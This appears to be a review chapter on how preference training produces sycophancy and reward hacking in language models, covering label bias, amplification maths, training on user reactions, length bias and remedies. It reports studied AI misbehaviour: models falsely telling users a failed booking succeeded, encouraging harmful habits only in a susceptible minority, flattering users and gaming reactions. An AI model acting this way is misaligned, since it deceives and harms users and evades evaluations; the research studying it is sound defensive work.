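Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a cause of sycophancy in human preference labels. They had GPT-4 record how the two responses differed in each of 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, using 23 features such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and labellers also favoured truthful responses.

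That analysis did not separate agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made this distinction in three datasets of human choices. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each response agreed with it. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed more with the claim than the other response did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

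| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is reasonable, because the user was right in those cases. The 23.4-point figure from Chatbot Arena is worrying because people favoured responses that supported their mistaken moral views.

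Ties were common, but when the two responses differed in agreement, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. This is slightly above the 57% that made flattery common in the earlier calculation, although agreement is often appropriate and the more agreeable response may also have been better in other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these labels, but they warn that even justified agreement could teach a model that agreeing earns reward.

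AI labellers can have the same bias if their instructions encourage it. In another experiment, the researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to cause sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony told the judge to reward responses that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 1,000 steps using each set of instructions, and also using a version that favoured the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions promoted the value and 36.9% when they discouraged it. With 20 values picked at random, promoting the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

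### When training amplifies the bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward makes agreement with a false belief more common. If the KL penalty is strong, the result depends on average scores. Let p be the share of the reference policy's responses that agree with the false belief, and let the gap be their average reward minus that of the responses that correct it. Then

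change in p ≈ p × (1 − p) × gap / β

Training has the largest effect on questions where the reference policy agrees about half the time, because the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when it agrees half the time and 0.0475 when it agrees 5% of the time.

With a weaker penalty, the highest scores matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing responses score 0, but the tenth is so charming that it scores 3. Agreeing responses average only 0.3, yet the best policy agrees more often than the reference policy once β is small enough:

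| β | Share of agreeing responses |
|---|---|
| Reference | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 22.7% |

The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

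Optimisation can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the reward. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to praise work that the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But best-of-n sampling with the same preference model reduced the repetition of users' mistakes.

### Learning from real users' reactions

Despite these risks, there are good reasons to train on user feedback. It costs almost nothing per label, covers what people actually ask, and comes from the person who needed the answer. Outsiders can be poor substitutes for that person, as the AI labellers were in the study of personalised chatbots. Negative ratings are useful too, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out.

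Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested this at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can react to a message with a heart, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict this reaction, using a million responses, a tenth of which had received hearts. The model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users.

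They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on this reward and on helpfulness and safety rewards based on expert labels, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The helpfulness and safety weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Real users tried three versions, each on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
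|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gains are relative, so a 28% gain is a rise from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, but the model also learned to end conversations. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. The model given the largest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed something unclear. Raising the rate of goodbyes from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 0.02 nats of divergence, so the KL penalty barely discouraged it.

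The paper's summary says that training maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. The version with the smaller weight supports the claim better. The researchers also found that the heart predictor was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, so it is unsafe to use alone.

### Manipulating a susceptible minority

Users differ in what they reward, and a model that can distinguish between them may learn to treat them differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied this with simulated users. Llama 3 8B Instruct talked to them, and another language model rated its responses from the user's point of view. The researchers marked the top sixteenth of conversations desirable and the bottom sixteenth undesirable, trained the model on them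 with KTO at β = 0.1, and repeated the process.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking system always failed. Simulated users could not see the error and gave poor ratings when told about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation such as drinking or gambling, and the model learned to encourage it.

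The researchers then made only 2% of the users in this second scenario susceptible. These users rewarded encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. The model could read a short profile of each user, and it learned to encourage the harmful habits of the susceptible users and give everyone else good advice. It did this even when the profiles did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

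The average divergence from the reference policy can stay small even when training makes a policy much more harmful to a few users. For example, if the reference policy encourages a harmful habit in 0.1% of its responses, and training raises this to 50% for 2% of users, the divergence is 2.8 nats for those users but only 0.06 nats averaged over all users.

The obvious defences worked poorly. Mixing in publicly available safety data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of the trip. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after training, and adding safety data sometimes improved the scores without making the model safer.

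The experiment shows that a model trained with an ordinary preference method can learn to find and exploit a small group of users. It does not show how common this would be in a real product, because the simulated users were more extreme than most real ones and the booking system failed every time. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) also reports this kind of targeting after training for user satisfaction on a mixed population. When the user's type is hidden, preference learning should in theory optimise for an average over the types instead.

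### Length bias

The bias towards longer answers is the easiest to measure in preference labels. Longer answers often contain more useful detail, so labellers reasonably prefer them, but a model can learn to write longer answers without adding useful detail.

A policy can also write longer responses while diverging little from the reference. If the reference policy stops after each sentence with probability 0.2, it writes five sentences on average. A policy that stops with probability 0.1, but otherwise writes as the reference does, averages ten sentences with a divergence of only 0.37 nats.

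DPO may increase response length well beyond anything in the labelled data, as it did with bold headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment. Labels that rank 300-word responses above 200-word ones contain no information about how long a response should be at most.

Judges who prefer longer answers can hide the problem in evaluations. A length-controlled win rate corrects for this by fitting a logistic regression to the judges' choices, with the difference in length as an input, and calculating the win rate as if the lengths were equal. Suppose a new model's answers are 100 words longer than the baseline's and win 60% of comparisons, and in the regression the extra words add 0.3 to the log-odds of winning. Removing that effect lowers the log-odds from 0.41 to 0.11, which gives a corrected win rate of 53%.

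Correcting for length removed most of the gain that Yuan and colleagues measured on Mistral 7B Instruct. But the correction can remove real improvements if the extra words were useful, and it does not account for flattery or formatting. It is best to report the corrected and uncorrected figures along with the average length.

Developers can also deal with length before training. Han and colleagues checked that their heart predictor's scores had little correlation with length, and the average response length then changed by no more than 2%.

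### Checks and remedies

Before training, a developer can check what separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. The regression that Sharma and colleagues used is a practical way to do this, and counting how often the longer response won is a much simpler first test. A check for agreement should focus on cases where the user is wrong, since the average over all claims would have hidden the 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest giving more weight to types of example where people reward correction. This is sensible, but they did not test whether it produces a less sycophantic model.

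Before release, the developer should test specifically for each unwanted behaviour. Pairs of prompts work well for sycophancy. The tester asks for comments on the same argument twice, once saying "I wrote this" and once saying "I did not write this", and checks whether the praise changes. On a set of 3,298 prompts that invited inappropriate agreement, 14 models agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.2% to 47.9%. Adding a short profile of the user just before the question raised the rate by 7.0 percentage points on average and by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The tests should therefore include whatever memory the product uses.

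These tests also need prompts from the users most likely to be harmed. If a model gives harmful advice half the time to 2% of users, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will contain only about ten examples of that advice. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting responses to the kinds of prompt used in training, because general tests may not include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

Combining user reactions with expert labels helps only if the weights are right. Suppose a developer adds two weighted scores, one for predicted user reactions and one for helpfulness. A flattering answer scores 2 points higher than a frank one on reactions but 0.5 lower on helpfulness. With weights of 0.1 on reactions and 0.7 on helpfulness, the frank answer wins by 0.15. Raising the weight on reactions to 0.3 makes the flattering answer win by 0.25. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights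 was an effective way to limit exploitation of user reactions. They also propose rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but have not tested this.

Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common. They do not test the penalty in their experiments. It also requires a reliable detector of such agreement, and the policy could learn to fool the detector.

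The final judges should be people who did not supply the training labels, since people who reward flattery in training will probably reward it in the evaluation too. They also need enough knowledge to recognise a false answer. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd-workers a convincing response that supported a misconception and a truthful one that explained why the misconception was wrong. The workers did not hold the misconception, but they could not look anything up. They usually preferred the truthful response, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

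Having people other than the users label answers may also help during training. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who label answers to their own prompts reward agreement more, because they share the mistaken belief the prompt expresses. They did not test this. Comparing HH-RLHF with Chatbot Arena would not test it either, because people in both datasets judged answers in their own conversations. A better test would have users and outsiders label the same pairs of answers.
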